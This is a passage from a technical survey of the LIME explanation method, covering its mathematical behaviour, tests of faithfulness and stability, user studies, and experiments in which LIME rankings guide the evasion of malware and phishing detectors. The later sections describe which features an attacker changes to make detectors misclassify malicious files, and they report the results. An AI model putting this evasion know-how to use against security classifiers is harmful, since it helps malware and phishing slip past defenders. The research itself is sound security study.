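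Sampling the features independently also discards the correlations between them, which affects what a weight means. In Spambase, the weight for the longest run of capitals describes the effect of changing that feature alone, which a spammer often can't do. The weight may also reflect how the classifier scores rows that no e-mail could produce.

Some variants avoid such rows by imitating the data more closely. Knab and colleagues list GMM-LIME, which fits a mixture of bell curves to the data and samples from it. The proof about unused features no longer applies to these variants. If the classifier uses only the total length of capital runs, the length of the longest run can still get a nonzero weight, because it helps predict where the total lies within its interval.

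### What happens to a linear model

For a linear model, LIME's weight for a feature converges to the model's coefficient for that feature times a multiplier. The multiplier is the mean of LIME's draws in the interval containing the input's value, minus the average of the corresponding means for the other intervals. The kernel width has no effect.

The multiplier can be positive, negative or zero. Suppose a filter adds 0.02 to the score for each link, and LIME again splits the number of links into four intervals at 1, 3 and 8. If the values it samples in these intervals average 0.5, 2, 5 and 12.5 links, the weights are as follows.

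| Input's interval | Mean links inside | Mean of the other three intervals | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| links ≤ 1 | 0.5 | 6.5 | −0.12 |
| 1 < links ≤ 3 | 2 | 6 | −0.08 |
| 3 < links ≤ 8 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| links > 8 | 12.5 | 2.5 | +0.20 |

Each link raises the score by the same amount in every row. The minus sign on "links ≤ 1" means that having so few links counts in the message's favour, not that more links would lower the score. In the third row the feature disappears, although the filter still uses it just as much.

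Garreau and von Luxburg made the weights disappear this way in an experiment with a linear model of ten features, reference data spread evenly between −10 and 10, and an input near the middle of the range. With four intervals per feature, LIME gave the features clearly nonzero weights. With five, the input fell into the middle interval for every feature, the averages on either side balanced, and all ten weights dropped to almost zero.

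Unlike LIME, kernel SHAP, a version of SHAP that also fits a linear model to altered inputs, gives a feature of a linear model a weight of λ times the difference between the feature's actual value and its mean. If the mean is 5 links, the link count of a message with 7 links gets a weight of +0.04 from kernel SHAP and 0 from LIME. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of such methods, describes kernel SHAP as the special case of LIME's general recipe in which a particular kernel and no penalty make the weights equal the Shapley values. LIME's own kernel doesn't satisfy the axioms behind Shapley values, so there is no reason to expect its weights to match kernel SHAP's.

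### Constant inside an interval, with a jump at the edge

The formula depends on the input only through the intervals its values fall in. Two inputs that share all their intervals therefore get the same explanation, apart from noise, as the messages with 6 and 7 links did. Garreau and von Luxburg confirmed this on a wine-quality model, where explanations for other wines in the same intervals were indistinguishable from the original wine's.

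This makes LIME stable against small changes unless they cross the edge of an interval. In the linear example, going from 8 links to 9 raises the weight of the link count from 0 to +0.20, while the score rises by only 0.02. The weights of other features can also change, because crossing the edge changes which samples count as near.

The surrogate model also can't match the classifier's score at every input, because it gives the same score to all inputs in the same set of intervals, while the classifier's scores usually vary there. Garreau and von Luxburg suggest using more and narrower intervals, or none, if the exact value matters.

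*Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (Koriche, Lagniez and Tran, 2026) requires an explanation to match the model's output exactly at the input being explained. Each explanation uses at most k features, coded −1 or +1, whose contributions must add up to that output. In the paper's example, a model gives a loan applicant an interest rate of 8%. A low debt ratio contributes −3 points and a short credit history contributes +11, for a total of 8.

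They judge an explanation by its "relevance error", which measures how far the model's outputs differ from the one being explained, among inputs for which the weights give the same total. Minimising this error is computationally intractable for neural networks, so they minimise an ordinary fitting error instead. They prove that the relevance error is at most (1 + e^(−σ))^k times the fitting error, where k is the number of features and σ controls how tightly the samples cluster around the input. With five features, the multiplier is 32 at σ = 0, when samples are spread evenly over all combinations, and about 1.9 at σ = 2.

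In tests by Koriche and colleagues, LIME kept to the permitted number of features but systematically failed to match the model's output at the input being explained. It sometimes fitted the surrounding samples better than their own methods did, which they attribute to LIME not being required to match the model at that input. Their methods had lower relevance error throughout, but they were designed to minimise that error, so the result is stronger evidence against LIME's accuracy at the input than for their methods overall.

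### How the kernel width can reverse a sign

The kernel width doesn't affect LIME's weights for a linear model, but it does when features interact. Suppose a filter gives messages from new accounts a score of 0.8 if they have more than 8 links and 0.2 otherwise. Older accounts often send newsletters, so the filter gives their messages 0.2 if they have more than 8 links and 0.5 otherwise. The message to explain comes from a new account and has 12 links, and the first quartile of account age again separates new accounts from older ones.

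The weight of "links > 8" is a weighted average of two effects, +0.6 among new accounts and −0.3 among older accounts, and the kernel width sets the proportions. The weight therefore changes with the kernel width even when the classifier and the message stay the same. At a width of 0.5, new accounts have 71% of the influence and the weight is +0.34. At the default of 1.06, they have 34% and the weight is about +0.01. At a very large width, they have 25% and the weight is −0.08.

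Garreau and von Luxburg observed such a reversal for one feature of a wine-quality model. They call this worrying because users see the largest weights, and they recommend large widths, where the weights at least stop changing. A stable weight can still be wrong for a particular input. In the example, the stable weight is −0.08, yet removing links from this message lowers its score from 0.8 to 0.2.

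They also write that every weight approaches zero as the width approaches zero. That doesn't follow from their formula, in which the width has no effect on a linear model's weights. The weights did vanish at tiny widths in their runs, most likely because almost no sample except the input had any influence, so the ridge penalty determined the result.

*Explaining the Explainer* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020), their first paper on LIME, found a different problem with the width. It analysed a simplified version of LIME that measures the distance between actual values instead of comparing intervals. In that version, a badly chosen width could remove an important feature even from the explanation of a linear model. Some variants of LIME also replace its distance measure, so the results for the default version may not apply to them.

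### False signals from decision trees

A decision tree cuts the space of inputs into rectangular boxes and gives every input in a box the same score. LIME's weights for a sum of models are the sums of its weights for each model, so we can work out its explanation of a whole tree from its explanation of a single box with a score of 1 inside and 0 everywhere else.

In an example with two features, each split into four intervals, the box fills exactly one of the 16 combinations. At the default width, LIME gives each feature a weight of +0.34 for an input inside the box, which is sensible. Another input shares the box's interval for the first feature but is three intervals away on the second. The score is zero at that input and everywhere around it, but LIME still gives the first feature a weight of +0.22 and the second −0.11.

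The reason is again the difference between samples inside and outside the input's interval for the first feature. The samples inside form a strip across the whole table that runs through the box, and no sample outside the strip falls in the box. LIME measures distance by counting the features that differ, so a box at the far end of the strip counts as much as one next to the input.

Garreau and von Luxburg demonstrated the effect on a tree they trained on a function with a single bump. They used LIME to explain one input near the bump and two far away that were aligned with it along the first feature. LIME gave that feature a large weight for all three inputs, although the tree was completely flat around the distant two. Models built from Gaussian kernels, which score an input by its closeness to stored examples, produce the same artefact.

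They expect the artefact to fade in tables with many features, where an input is less likely to line up with a box. That holds for boxes that restrict many features. But a shallow tree may test only two of 57 features, and the other 55 then drop out of the calculation, while the default width still grows with the number of columns. In this case the weight is +0.253 for an input inside the box and +0.249 for the distant input that lines up with it, so the artefact is stronger than in the two-feature table.

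### Without intervals, LIME estimates a slope

LIME is easier to analyse with the intervals switched off. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues, 2021) studies a version without them, called C-LIME. It draws samples from a bell curve centred on the input, gives them equal influence and fits an ordinary linear model to the actual values.

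They compared it with SmoothGrad, a method that needs access to the model's internals. SmoothGrad computes the gradient, meaning the slope of the score with respect to each feature, at many random points around the input and averages the results. With enough samples, the two methods give the same answer. If the samples have standard deviation σ in every direction, the weight of feature j is

β_j = cov(z_j, f(z)) / σ²

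where cov is the covariance, a measure of how the feature and the score vary together. An outsider who sees only scores can therefore estimate the smoothed slope of a model without opening it. The equality needs a score that changes smoothly. A decision tree is flat almost everywhere, so averaging its gradients gives zero, while C-LIME still detects the steps.

The explanations also change gradually: if the steepest slope of the score is G, moving the input a small distance changes the explanation by at most G/(2σ) times that distance. For example, with G = 0.2 and σ = 1, a move of 0.1 changes the explanation by at most 0.01. LIME with intervals has no such guarantee, because its explanation can jump when the input crosses the edge of an interval.

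Agarwal and colleagues tested this on simulated data and on small neural networks that predicted company bankruptcies from 15 features and online purchases from 11. About 100 samples were enough for the two methods to agree closely, far fewer than their theory requires. Agreement took more samples for a bankruptcy model with 86% accuracy than for one with 96%.

To come close to C-LIME, a user of the library must switch the intervals off and turn on "sample around instance". Even then, the kernel gives distant samples less influence.

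A slope also can't fully describe the score where the score curves. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) gives an informal lower bound on the error of any linear surrogate model near such an input. Within a small radius r, the error is at least proportional to r² and to the amount of curvature, so shrinking the neighbourhood reduces the error but never removes it.

### The corresponding results for text

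Mardaoui and Garreau (2020), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, proved a similar theorem for the explainer that deletes words. The weights converge to an explicit vector, and the weights for a sum of models are also the sum of each model's weights. The formula is more complicated because LIME first sets how many words to delete, so the words are not deleted independently of one another.

The results for simple text models are better than those for tabular data. If a classifier only checks whether one particular word is present, that word gets a weight of 1 and all others get 0. If it requires several words at once, each of them gets a clearly positive weight and the rest get almost none. With a large kernel width, two required words get roughly 0.5 each and three get roughly 0.3. These weights understate the effect of deleting a required word, which would lower the score by 1.

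Many text classifiers work from TF-IDF values, which are high for words that are frequent in a document and rare elsewhere. For a linear model on TF-IDF values, LIME gives each word a weight of about 1.36 times the word's coefficient times its TF-IDF value. Mardaoui and Garreau derived this formula for a very large width, but it also matched LIME's output at the default width.

The sign of a word's weight can still depend on the width. In one restaurant review, the word "came" had a negative weight at a width of about 0.1 and a positive one above 0.2 (the default is 0.25). The number of samples required for the guarantee is even less practical than for tables, because at the default width it includes a factor of about 10^69. As with tables, only the experiments show that 5,000 samples are enough.

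*Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) applies the text theorem to a simple attention model, a small version of the networks behind current language models. The predicted weights matched LIME's output well but were very different from gradient-based explanations of the same model. A word's weight is close to zero when the word contributes about the same as the placeholder for unknown words. The link between LIME and gradients therefore doesn't hold when LIME deletes words.

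### Acting on a weight

For tabular data, the difference formula shows when a weight's sign is reliable. If raising a feature never lowers the score, whatever the values of the other features, then the highest interval never gets a negative weight and the lowest never gets a positive one. This is because the values LIME draws in the highest interval are all larger than those it draws elsewhere, while the other features follow the same distribution in both groups, so the average score inside that interval can't be lower than the average outside. The same reasoning applies to the lowest interval, where the drawn values are all smaller. If raising the feature never raises the score, the signs are reversed.

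If a reader knows that a feature pushes the score in only one direction, they can therefore tell which direction from the sign of the weight on an extreme interval. This applies to every feature of a linear spam filter. For rare words, the sign on either interval is enough, because their only two intervals, absent and present, are both extreme. If "free > 0.00" has a positive weight in such a filter, removing the word will lower the score.

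The sign of a middle interval's weight is much weaker evidence, even when the classifier is linear, because moving above the interval and moving below it have opposite effects on the score, and the weight averages them. No weight shows where within an interval the score changes. When features interact, even the weight of the lowest or highest interval can have the wrong sign for the input being explained, as happens for the filter with newsletters at large widths.

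An auditor can treat a weight well above the noise as evidence that the classifier uses the feature, because the weights of unused features converge to zero. With 5,000 samples and scores split evenly between 0 and 1, the noise has a standard deviation of roughly 0.016, so a weight of 0.02 from a single run is weak evidence. A weight near zero doesn't show that the classifier ignores the feature, since the feature's effects may have cancelled out.

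The size of a weight predicts the effect of changing a feature only if the features contribute separately to the score. Even then, it predicts only the average effect over the values LIME might have drawn instead. Anyone who can query the classifier can find the actual effect by submitting the altered input, which takes one query, compared with 5,000 for the explanation. An applicant who has only the printed list of weights can't do this.

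## Tests of faithfulness, repeatability and usefulness to people

Researchers have tested two things that the theorems don't show: how well a short explanation from a few thousand samples describes a real classifier, and whether people make better decisions after reading it. The tests mostly used text and lists of yes-or-no features.

### Models whose features were known

Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on classifiers that people can read directly, so that they could compare each explanation with the words the model had actually used. They trained logistic regressions and decision trees to label reviews as positive or negative, using 2,000 book reviews and 2,000 DVD reviews, and allowed each model at most ten words per decision. LIME also listed ten words. On average, its explanations contained over 90% of the words the model had used, for both kinds of model and both sets of reviews.

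A simpler "greedy" procedure removes the most influential word, then the next, until the prediction changes. It did much worse on the decision trees, because removing a single word often has no effect on a tree's prediction. LIME removes several words at once, so it can detect words that matter only in combination.

The test conditions suited LIME. The explanation could list at least as many words as the model used. LIME used 15,000 samples, three times the library's default, and Ribeiro and colleagues tuned its settings by cross-validation. They also counted only whether a word appeared in the explanation, ignoring the sign and size of its weight. By that measure, LIME would score 100% on the message filter described earlier, although it gave the links almost no weight.

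### Altering the features that LIME ranks highest

Nobody has a list of the features that a neural network or a large random forest actually uses, so researchers alter the features that an explanation ranks highest and measure how much the classifier's answer changes. If the explanation is faithful, altering a few of these features should lower the classifier's score a lot.

The same result indicates how useful the explanation is to an attacker, who also wants to lower the score with few changes. If altering five listed features reverses most decisions, the list is faithful, and it also shows an attacker which features to change to evade the classifier. But an attacker can't always make the changes a researcher can. A researcher can set "permission to send text messages" to zero, but malware that makes its money from premium-rate messages needs that permission.

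Fan, Wei and colleagues (2020), in *Can We Trust Your Explanations?*, tested five explanation methods on Android malware. They described each app by 295 yes-or-no features, mostly permissions and calls to Android's programming interface, and trained random forests on five collections of malware mixed with apps from Google Play. They then reversed the values of the features each method ranked highest, up to 20 per app, and checked whether the predicted label changed. LIME did best, with nearly all the labels changing when its top-ranked features were reversed.

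Reversing only LIME's top five features changed fewer labels, 71% on the oldest collection. Fan and colleagues infer that in those cases the reversed features had to include a call that returns the phone's subscriber ID. They compared the explanation methods with one another but not with randomly picked features, so it's hard to say how much of the 71% to credit to LIME's ranking. Random picks would probably change far fewer labels.

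Warnecke, Arp and colleagues got weaker results on neural networks in *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security* (2019). They rebuilt four published security systems, deleted each input's top-ranked features one by one, and recorded the score of the original class. The table gives the area under the curve of that score against the number of features deleted. An area near 1 means the deletions barely affected the score, and a lower figure means a better explanation. Integrated gradients, in the last column, is a white-box method that adds up the slope of the score along a path from a neutral input to the real one.

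| System | What it examines | LIME | SHAP | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin+ | Android apps, thousands of features | 0.580 | 0.891 | 0.446 |
| Mimicus+ | PDF files, 135 features | 0.257 | 0.565 | 0.206 |
| DAMD | Android bytecode, up to 520,000 instructions | 0.919 | 0.966 | 0.499 |
| VulDeePecker | Source code, 50 tokens at a time | 0.571 | 0.869 | 0.574 |

LIME beat SHAP and LEMNA, the other two methods that need only query access, on all four systems. It matched integrated gradients on source code and came fairly close on PDF files, but its ranking on bytecode was almost worthless. An outsider who can only send queries therefore gets slightly worse explanations of the PDF detector than someone who has the network itself, and much worse explanations of the bytecode detector.

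Warnecke and colleagues recommend white-box methods to anyone who has the network, and LIME as the best of the black-box methods they tested. They suggest that outsiders could also train a copy model on the target's answers and run a white-box method on the copy. In their tests, the copy's top ten features matched about 70% of the original's on Drebin+ and about 55% on Mimicus+. These tests assumed unlimited queries to the target.

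Integrated gradients also showed that the PDF detector relied heavily on counts of JavaScript elements, which appeared in 88% of the malicious files and about 6% of the harmless ones. Warnecke and colleagues point out that an attacker might evade the detector by avoiding or disguising JavaScript.

### Empty explanations and other blind spots

LIME sometimes produces no usable explanation. In Drebin+, only a few features mark an app as malicious, while many make it look harmless. Deleting random features from a harmless app therefore hardly ever makes the network call it malicious, which leaves LIME with no change in the output to explain. Warnecke and colleagues found that a useful explanation is sometimes possible when as few as 5% of the samples get the opposite label, but only 31% of the harmless apps reached that level.

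This failure is worse for defenders than for attackers. Deleting features from a malicious app easily produces samples that the network accepts, so LIME can explain why the network caught the app. An analyst asking why the network let an app through will often get no explanation. LIME's own table explainer can add features as well as remove them, so it might fail less often, but it would rarely add one that is rare in the reference table.

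Deletion tests also can't reveal an important feature that an explanation leaves out, because they check only the features it lists. In the message filter, LIME ranks account age first, and changing the age lowers the score to 0.1. LIME would pass the test, although its explanation gives the links almost no weight. A score can also fall because the altered row is unlike anything in the training data, even if the deleted features didn't support the original answer.

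Fan and colleagues also compared the features LIME picked out for three families of malware with analysts' descriptions of what the malware does. For a family that poses as an installer and sends premium-rate messages, LIME listed the permissions to install packages and send messages. This makes the explanations plausible, but it doesn't show that they are true of the classifier, since a model can catch the same malware using an accidental clue.

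Other explanation methods aren't much help in checking LIME's explanations either, because the methods tend to disagree. When Fan and colleagues compared the top features from their five methods for the same app and the same classifier, the average agreement was below 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. In one example, LIME counted the permission to read text messages as evidence of malware, while SHAP counted it as evidence against.

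### Running LIME again on the same input

Warnecke and colleagues used LIME to explain the same inputs three times and measured what fraction of the top ten features (top 50 for bytecode) two runs shared. The average overlap was 0.480 on Drebin+, 0.446 on Mimicus+, 0.446 on VulDeePecker and 0.040 on DAMD. Two random selections of ten from VulDeePecker's 50 tokens would overlap by 0.20 on average, so LIME did only a little more than twice as well as chance there. On DAMD, which analyzes bytecode, two runs shared an average of two instructions out of 50.

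The LIME library is probably more stable than these figures suggest. Warnecke and colleagues wrote their own version, which used 500 samples where the library uses 5,000. Sampling noise shrinks with the square root of the number of samples, so their version had about three times as much noise. When an input has thousands of features, 500 samples are also fewer than the weights LIME has to estimate.

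Fan and colleagues, also working on Android malware, put LIME's stability at around 0.85, but they measured the overlap between explanations from nearly identical random forests with 98 to 101 trees. If they drew new samples for each forest, that figure includes the sampling noise, and two runs on one forest should overlap at least as much. Their apps had 295 features, not thousands, which may explain much of the gap.

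LIME may also become less stable as inputs get longer. *Causal Explanations of Process Monitor Predictions* (2026) studied classifiers that predict the outcome of a process from a sequence of logged events. With a neural network as the classifier, LIME tended to be less stable on datasets with longer average sequences (a correlation of about −0.66). With XGBoost, a model made of many small decision trees, the correlation was only −0.16.

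The stability of LIME's explanations also varied with the type of classifier in *Measuring the Fragility of Trust* (2026), which scored explanations on business tables using an index where higher means more stable. LIME's scores for four tree-based classifiers ranged from 0.800 to 0.829 on a telecoms dataset and from 0.636 to 0.791 on a German credit dataset. Random forests had the highest score on both datasets, and LIME scored below SHAP in every comparison.

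LIME explains an image using a small number of patches. *Inpainting Insights* (2026) ran LIME ten times on each of 100 images and compared the rankings of the top ten patches. Agreement between runs was 0.889 (1 means complete agreement) when the hidden patches were replaced with a plain fill. It fell to 0.852 and 0.723 with two methods that used more realistic content instead.

Features usually change rank between runs of LIME because their weights are close together. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) confirmed in simulations with five and ten features that rankings are more stable when the weights are well separated. It also found that the number of runs had little effect on the stability estimate for LIME, although with only five runs one dataset looked more stable than it was. Running LIME several times can therefore help a reader see which features keep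 their rank. If two features keep swapping ranks, their weights are probably about the same, so their order means little.

### Settings and the choice of input

Two explanations of the same classifier can differ because LIME's samples are random, because its settings differ, or because the inputs differ. Zhang, Song and colleagues (2019) separated these three causes in *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?*

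One experiment used synthetic data with eight features, divided into six regions by a decision tree. In each region, the correct label depended on only three features, which differed between regions. A random forest was trained on this data. LIME then explained one point from each region 100 times, and the top three features were recorded in each run.

In several regions, LIME mostly chose the features that separate the regions and missed those that decide the label inside the region. The samples were spread so widely that most fell in other regions, so more runs wouldn't have helped. When Zhang and colleagues reduced the spread to a tenth for one point, LIME found all three local features. The same change helped with a second type of classifier, but one of the misleading features remained.

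They describe the wide spread as LIME's default, although the library samples this way only if the user changes two settings. *Regional Explanations* (2026) reports that LIME still has trouble finding the locally important features of a model that follows different rules in different regions, and that the kernel width is hard to tune when there are many features.

Zhang and colleagues used LIME to explain how a classifier had sorted two newsgroup posts into electronics or cryptography. For one post, LIME chose the words "crypto", "sternlight" and "netcom" in all 100 runs, which the researchers considered relevant. For the other, it chose words unrelated to either topic. Someone who saw only the first explanation would trust the classifier more than someone who saw only the second. But the first explanation is also somewhat suspect, because "sternlight" looks like a surname and Netcom was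 an internet provider. Ribeiro and colleagues had warned that classifiers trained on these newsgroups pick up the names of frequent posters.

Fan and colleagues found that LIME's explanations of apps from the same malware family shared 84% of their top five features on average, compared with 23% for apps from different families. The explanations therefore reflected real properties of the apps. An attacker who has an explanation for one app may also learn a good deal about how the classifier treats others in the same family.

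LIME gave consistent results in another of Zhang and colleagues' tests, which involved COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates how likely a criminal defendant is to reoffend. They couldn't query COMPAS, so they trained a random forest to imitate its risk ratings. Across 50 runs on each of two defendants rated high-risk, LIME kept choosing the same five features, including race and age. They took this as a sign that COMPAS itself probably uses demographic information. But the explanations describe the forest, and repeated runs can't show whether it used race as a stand-in for information that only COMPAS had.

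### What the repaired versions achieve

Knab and colleagues sort the problems that LIME's variants address into five classes: locality, fidelity, interpretability, stability and efficiency. Locality problems arise when the samples don't represent the area around the input, and fidelity problems arise when the surrogate model doesn't match the classifier. Of the 48 variants in their table, 20 target stability, and 11 of those also target fidelity. The stability class covers changes in the explanation between runs, after a small edit to the input and after retraining the classifier, so a variant described as improving stability may have solved only one of these problems.

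The best-known repairs change different parts of LIME. S-LIME estimates how many samples a stable explanation needs. BayLIME fits the surrogate model with Bayesian regression, which can combine the samples with prior beliefs about the weights. GLIME changes the sampling distribution so that the samples lie close to the input. DLIME groups the training data into clusters and uses real rows from the input's neighbourhood instead of random samples.

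*ITL-LIME* (2025) introduces a variant that borrows real rows from a related dataset, and compares it with several of these methods. The paper measures how far the selected features overlap when each method explains the same input repeatedly. In one setting, standard LIME scored 0.79, US-LIME (which samples near the decision boundary) 0.91 and S-LIME 0.97. In another, LIME scored 0.87, S-LIME 0.99 and BayLIME a perfect 1. The new method scored 1 throughout, though its inventors ran the comparison themselves.

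Fixing the seed of LIME's random-number generator gives it a perfect score for repeatability without making its explanations more accurate. DLIME also scored 1 in that comparison, although *ITL-LIME* rates it as less faithful than the new method. Fan and colleagues make the same point with an edge detector, a program that outlines the shapes in an image. As an explanation method, it would be perfectly stable because its output doesn't depend on the classifier.

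Improving one quality can worsen another. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* found that linear surrogate models gave very stable but overly simple explanations, while more flexible surrogates matched the classifier better but could vary between runs.

It is hard to say which LIME variant is best. Knab and colleagues found that half of the variants had no public code, and that many papers compare a new variant only with standard LIME. Papers that also compare it with other variants usually choose S-LIME or BayLIME, because the code for those two is available.

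The simplest way to reduce the noise in LIME's weights is to draw more samples. Quadrupling the number of samples halves a weight's standard deviation, so in the case worked out earlier, going from 5,000 samples to 20,000 would reduce it from roughly 0.016 to 0.008. This is easy for the model's owner, but an outsider needs 15,000 extra queries.

### The 2016 experiments with people

Ribeiro and colleagues began by simulating readers. They trained pairs of random forests whose accuracies were nearly equal on validation data, where ten artificial features gave misleading clues, but differed by at least 5 percentage points on test data. A simulated reader who distrusted the artificial features picked the better forest more reliably with LIME's explanations than with the greedy procedure's. The simulation assumes that readers can recognise a bad feature, an assumption that needs testing on people.

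Ribeiro and colleagues then asked Amazon Mechanical Turk workers, who knew something about religion but weren't machine-learning experts, to choose between two versions of the classifier that separates posts on atheism from posts on Christianity. For one version, the researchers had removed many of the misleading words from the training data by hand. The original scored 94.0% on held-out newsgroup posts and the cleaned version 88.6%, so a developer who relied on that test would have chosen the original. But on a new collection of 1,638 web pages about religion, the original scored 57.3% and the cleaned version 69.0%.

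Each worker saw explanations from both classifiers side by side, six words for each of six posts, and said which classifier would do better in the real world. There were four groups of 100 workers, one for each combination of explanation method (LIME or the greedy procedure) and way of picking the posts (SP-LIME's selection method or chance). All four groups were good at identifying the better classifier. Workers did better with LIME than with the greedy procedure, and using SP-LIME's method to pick the posts helped a great deal. Every group saw explanations, so the experiment doesn't show how well people would have done by reading the posts alone.

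In the next experiment, workers improved the worse classifier. Ten people each looked at explanations of ten posts and marked words that the classifier should not use. Ribeiro and colleagues retrained it without each person's marked words, which produced ten new classifiers, and showed each one to five more people. After three rounds they had 250 classifiers. The process removed an average of 200 words when SP-LIME chose the posts, and accuracy on the web pages rose. Each round took 3.6 minutes on average. The workers largely agreed on which words to remove, and 174 of the 200 were each chosen by at least half of them.

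This is good evidence that people without technical training can use LIME to find faults when the features are ordinary words. Anyone can see that "Posting" has nothing to do with atheism, but few people could say whether a call that returns a phone's subscriber ID is a sensible clue to malware or a coincidence in the data.

In the best-known experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies. Every wolf in the 20 training photographs stood in snow and no husky did, so the classifier learned to detect snow. They showed ten of its predictions, two of them wrong, to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course, first without explanations and then with them.

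| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow as a possible clue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The rise from 12 to 25 is strong evidence that the explanations revealed the fault. The fall in trust is harder to interpret, because the same students answered twice and no comparison group looked at the pictures a second time without explanations. The students also never judged a good classifier, so the experiment cannot rule out that LIME makes people suspicious of every model. It does not show how people respond when an explanation is wrong, or when a dishonest owner has built the model to produce harmless-looking explanations.

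### Later studies of what people can do with an explanation

Knab and colleagues note that user studies since then have followed no standard procedure, and that some ask participants to work with explanations while others only ask which one looks best. In *Why Model Why?* (2020), Dieber and Kirrane ran a usability study of LIME on tabular data with people who had never used it. Such a study can show whether people find the output understandable, but not whether they have understood the classifier.

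Hase and Bansal tested understanding more directly in *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) by asking people to predict a classifier's answers on new inputs. They compared five kinds of explanation on text and tabular data and found clear benefits in very few cases, one of which was LIME on tabular data. When participants had to predict how an edit would change the answer, the clear benefit came instead from a method that explains a decision by comparison with typical examples. People's ratings of the explanations didn't predict how much the explanations helped them.

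A rejected applicant and an attacker both need to predict the effect of an edit. Sokol and Flach (2020), in *Explainability Fact Sheets*, distinguish an explanation that people can act on from one that describes causes. An explanation may correctly show which change would alter the classifier's answer without showing what causes the outcome in the world. A doctor who confuses the two could draw the wrong conclusion about a patient. The distinction doesn't matter to an attacker, who only wants a different answer. Sokol and Flach propose that every explanation method come with a fact sheet that covers, among other things, how much information its explanations leak about the model and its training data.

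*Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2022), by Arora, Pruthi and colleagues, put people in a role close to an attacker's. Participants edited hotel reviews to make a fake-review detector less confident in its original answer. Those given explanations saw them while practising but not during the test. When the detector was a simple linear model, people who had seen its word weights lowered its confidence more than people who had seen no explanation. When it was BERT, a neural language model, popular methods for explaining single predictions gave no such advantage. Participants did manipulate BERT effectively after seeing the word weights of a linear model trained to imitate it. In this experiment, knowing which words the detector generally favoured helped people mislead it more than explanations of individual decisions did.

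## Experiments in which explanations guide evasion

In the hotel-review experiment, people studied explanations and then misled a detector by hand. Security researchers have automated this process, mostly against malware detectors. Their programs rank features by how much they contributed to a detection, change some near the top and check whether the detector still flags the input. How much the ranking helps depends on where the attacker gets it and how well the attack would have worked without it.

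### Where the attacker gets an explanation

An attacker may get an explanation from the target itself. *A Robust and Explainable Transformer-Based Framework for Phishing Email Detection* (2025) describes a detector that turns its score and LIME's top words into a short plain-language summary. If a mail service showed these summaries to anyone who submitted a message, a phisher could submit a draft and see which words got it flagged.

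If the target returns only scores, the attacker can run LIME on it himself, which takes thousands of queries. He can also train his own detector, explain its decisions, and hope that the same features matter to the target. This second approach, which relies on transfer, doesn't require LIME because he can inspect his own model directly.

Amich and Eshete (2021), in *Explanation-Guided Diagnosis of Machine Learning Evasion Attacks*, used LIME to choose which features to change. Other groups ran similar studies with SHAP or methods that read a model's internals, so their results are evidence about ranking features in general, not about LIME. None of the targets in these studies sent out explanations, so the studies provide little direct evidence about attackers who receive explanations from their target.

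### LIME against Windows malware detectors

Amich and Eshete attacked seven detectors of Windows malware. Five used CuckooTrace, a collection of 40,000 programs, half of them malicious, that the researchers had run in a test environment. Each of its 1,549 yes-or-no features records whether a program took a particular action while running, such as calling a system function or loading a library. The other two detectors used EMBER, a public dataset with more than 2,300 features that can be read from a program file without running it.

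The attacker knew nothing about the detectors except which features they used. The data for LIME came from programs outside the detectors' training data, as an outsider's data probably would.

In the unguided attack, he changed a malicious program's features step by step until the detector called it harmless. On CuckooTrace he could only add features, never remove them. The guided attack changed only features that LIME had weighted towards "malicious". An absent feature can have such a weight, just as the absence of "george" can count towards spam, and adding the feature should then lower the score. (Amich and Eshete describe LIME as randomly setting features to zero. A version that did only that could give no weight to an absent feature, so they presumably used something closer to the library's table explainer.)

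The table shows the detectors' accuracy before and after each attack. Extra trees and LightGBM, like a random forest, pool many decision trees.

| Detector | Dataset | Before | After unguided changes | After changes guided by LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small neural network | CuckooTrace | 96% | 6.05% | 0% |
| Logistic regression | CuckooTrace | 95% | 21.75% | 0% |
| Random forest | CuckooTrace | 96% | 18.61% | 0% |
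| Decision tree | CuckooTrace | 96% | 7.8% | 1.41% |
| Extra trees | CuckooTrace | 96% | 16.27% | 0% |
| LightGBM | EMBER | 97.3% | 56.06% | 27.16% |
| Deep neural network | EMBER | 93% | 12.08% | 11.7% |

The unguided changes lowered accuracy by about 76 percentage points, and LIME guidance lowered it by a further 14 points on average. This further drop was largest for LightGBM, the detector that had best withstood the unguided attack. Guidance made almost no difference on EMBER's deep neural network, where accuracy fell from 12.08% to 11.7%.

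Amich and Eshete mainly asked whether an attack succeeds because of the changes the attacker makes. After each attack, they explained the classifier's new answer, using LIME for the seven malware detectors and SHAP for an image classifier, and checked whether the changed features pushed that answer towards or away from the correct label. On average, 36% of the unguided changes pushed it towards the correct label, and only 55% of the altered inputs had changes that mostly helped the attack. They conclude that an attack can have a high evasion rate even when many of its changes are poorly chosen.

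That conclusion depends on the explanations being accurate. When LIME guided the changes made to fool the random forest, the forest's accuracy was zero, but 51% of the changed features still pointed towards "malicious" afterwards. The changes may have worked only in combination, or LIME may have described the forest badly. Amich and Eshete suspect that a linear surrogate model is a poor fit for random forests.

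The experiment compared evasion rates but not query counts. CuckooTrace has 1,549 yes-or-no features, so an attacker could switch each one separately and see exactly how each change affects the program's score. This would take at most 1,549 queries, compared with LIME's default of 5,000. It would miss the effects of combinations of features, but a LIME explanation doesn't list those either.

### Explaining a model of one's own

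In *Generating End-to-End Adversarial Examples for Malware Classifiers Using Explainability*, Rosenberg, Meir and colleagues (2020) studied an attacker who sees only the target's labels. The attacker trains his own neural network and uses an explanation of its decision on a piece of malware to rank the file's features. He then alters highly ranked features that are easy to change until the target classifies the file as harmless. He wants to alter few features because modifying a working program is laborious and an odd-looking file may set off other alarms.

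The target was a tree-based detector for EMBER with 97.57% accuracy. The researchers attacked it with all 97,570 malicious test files it had detected, using four explanation methods: SHAP and three that use a network's internals. The results hardly differed between methods, so the table gives the range for all four, beside the results for a random ranking of the features.

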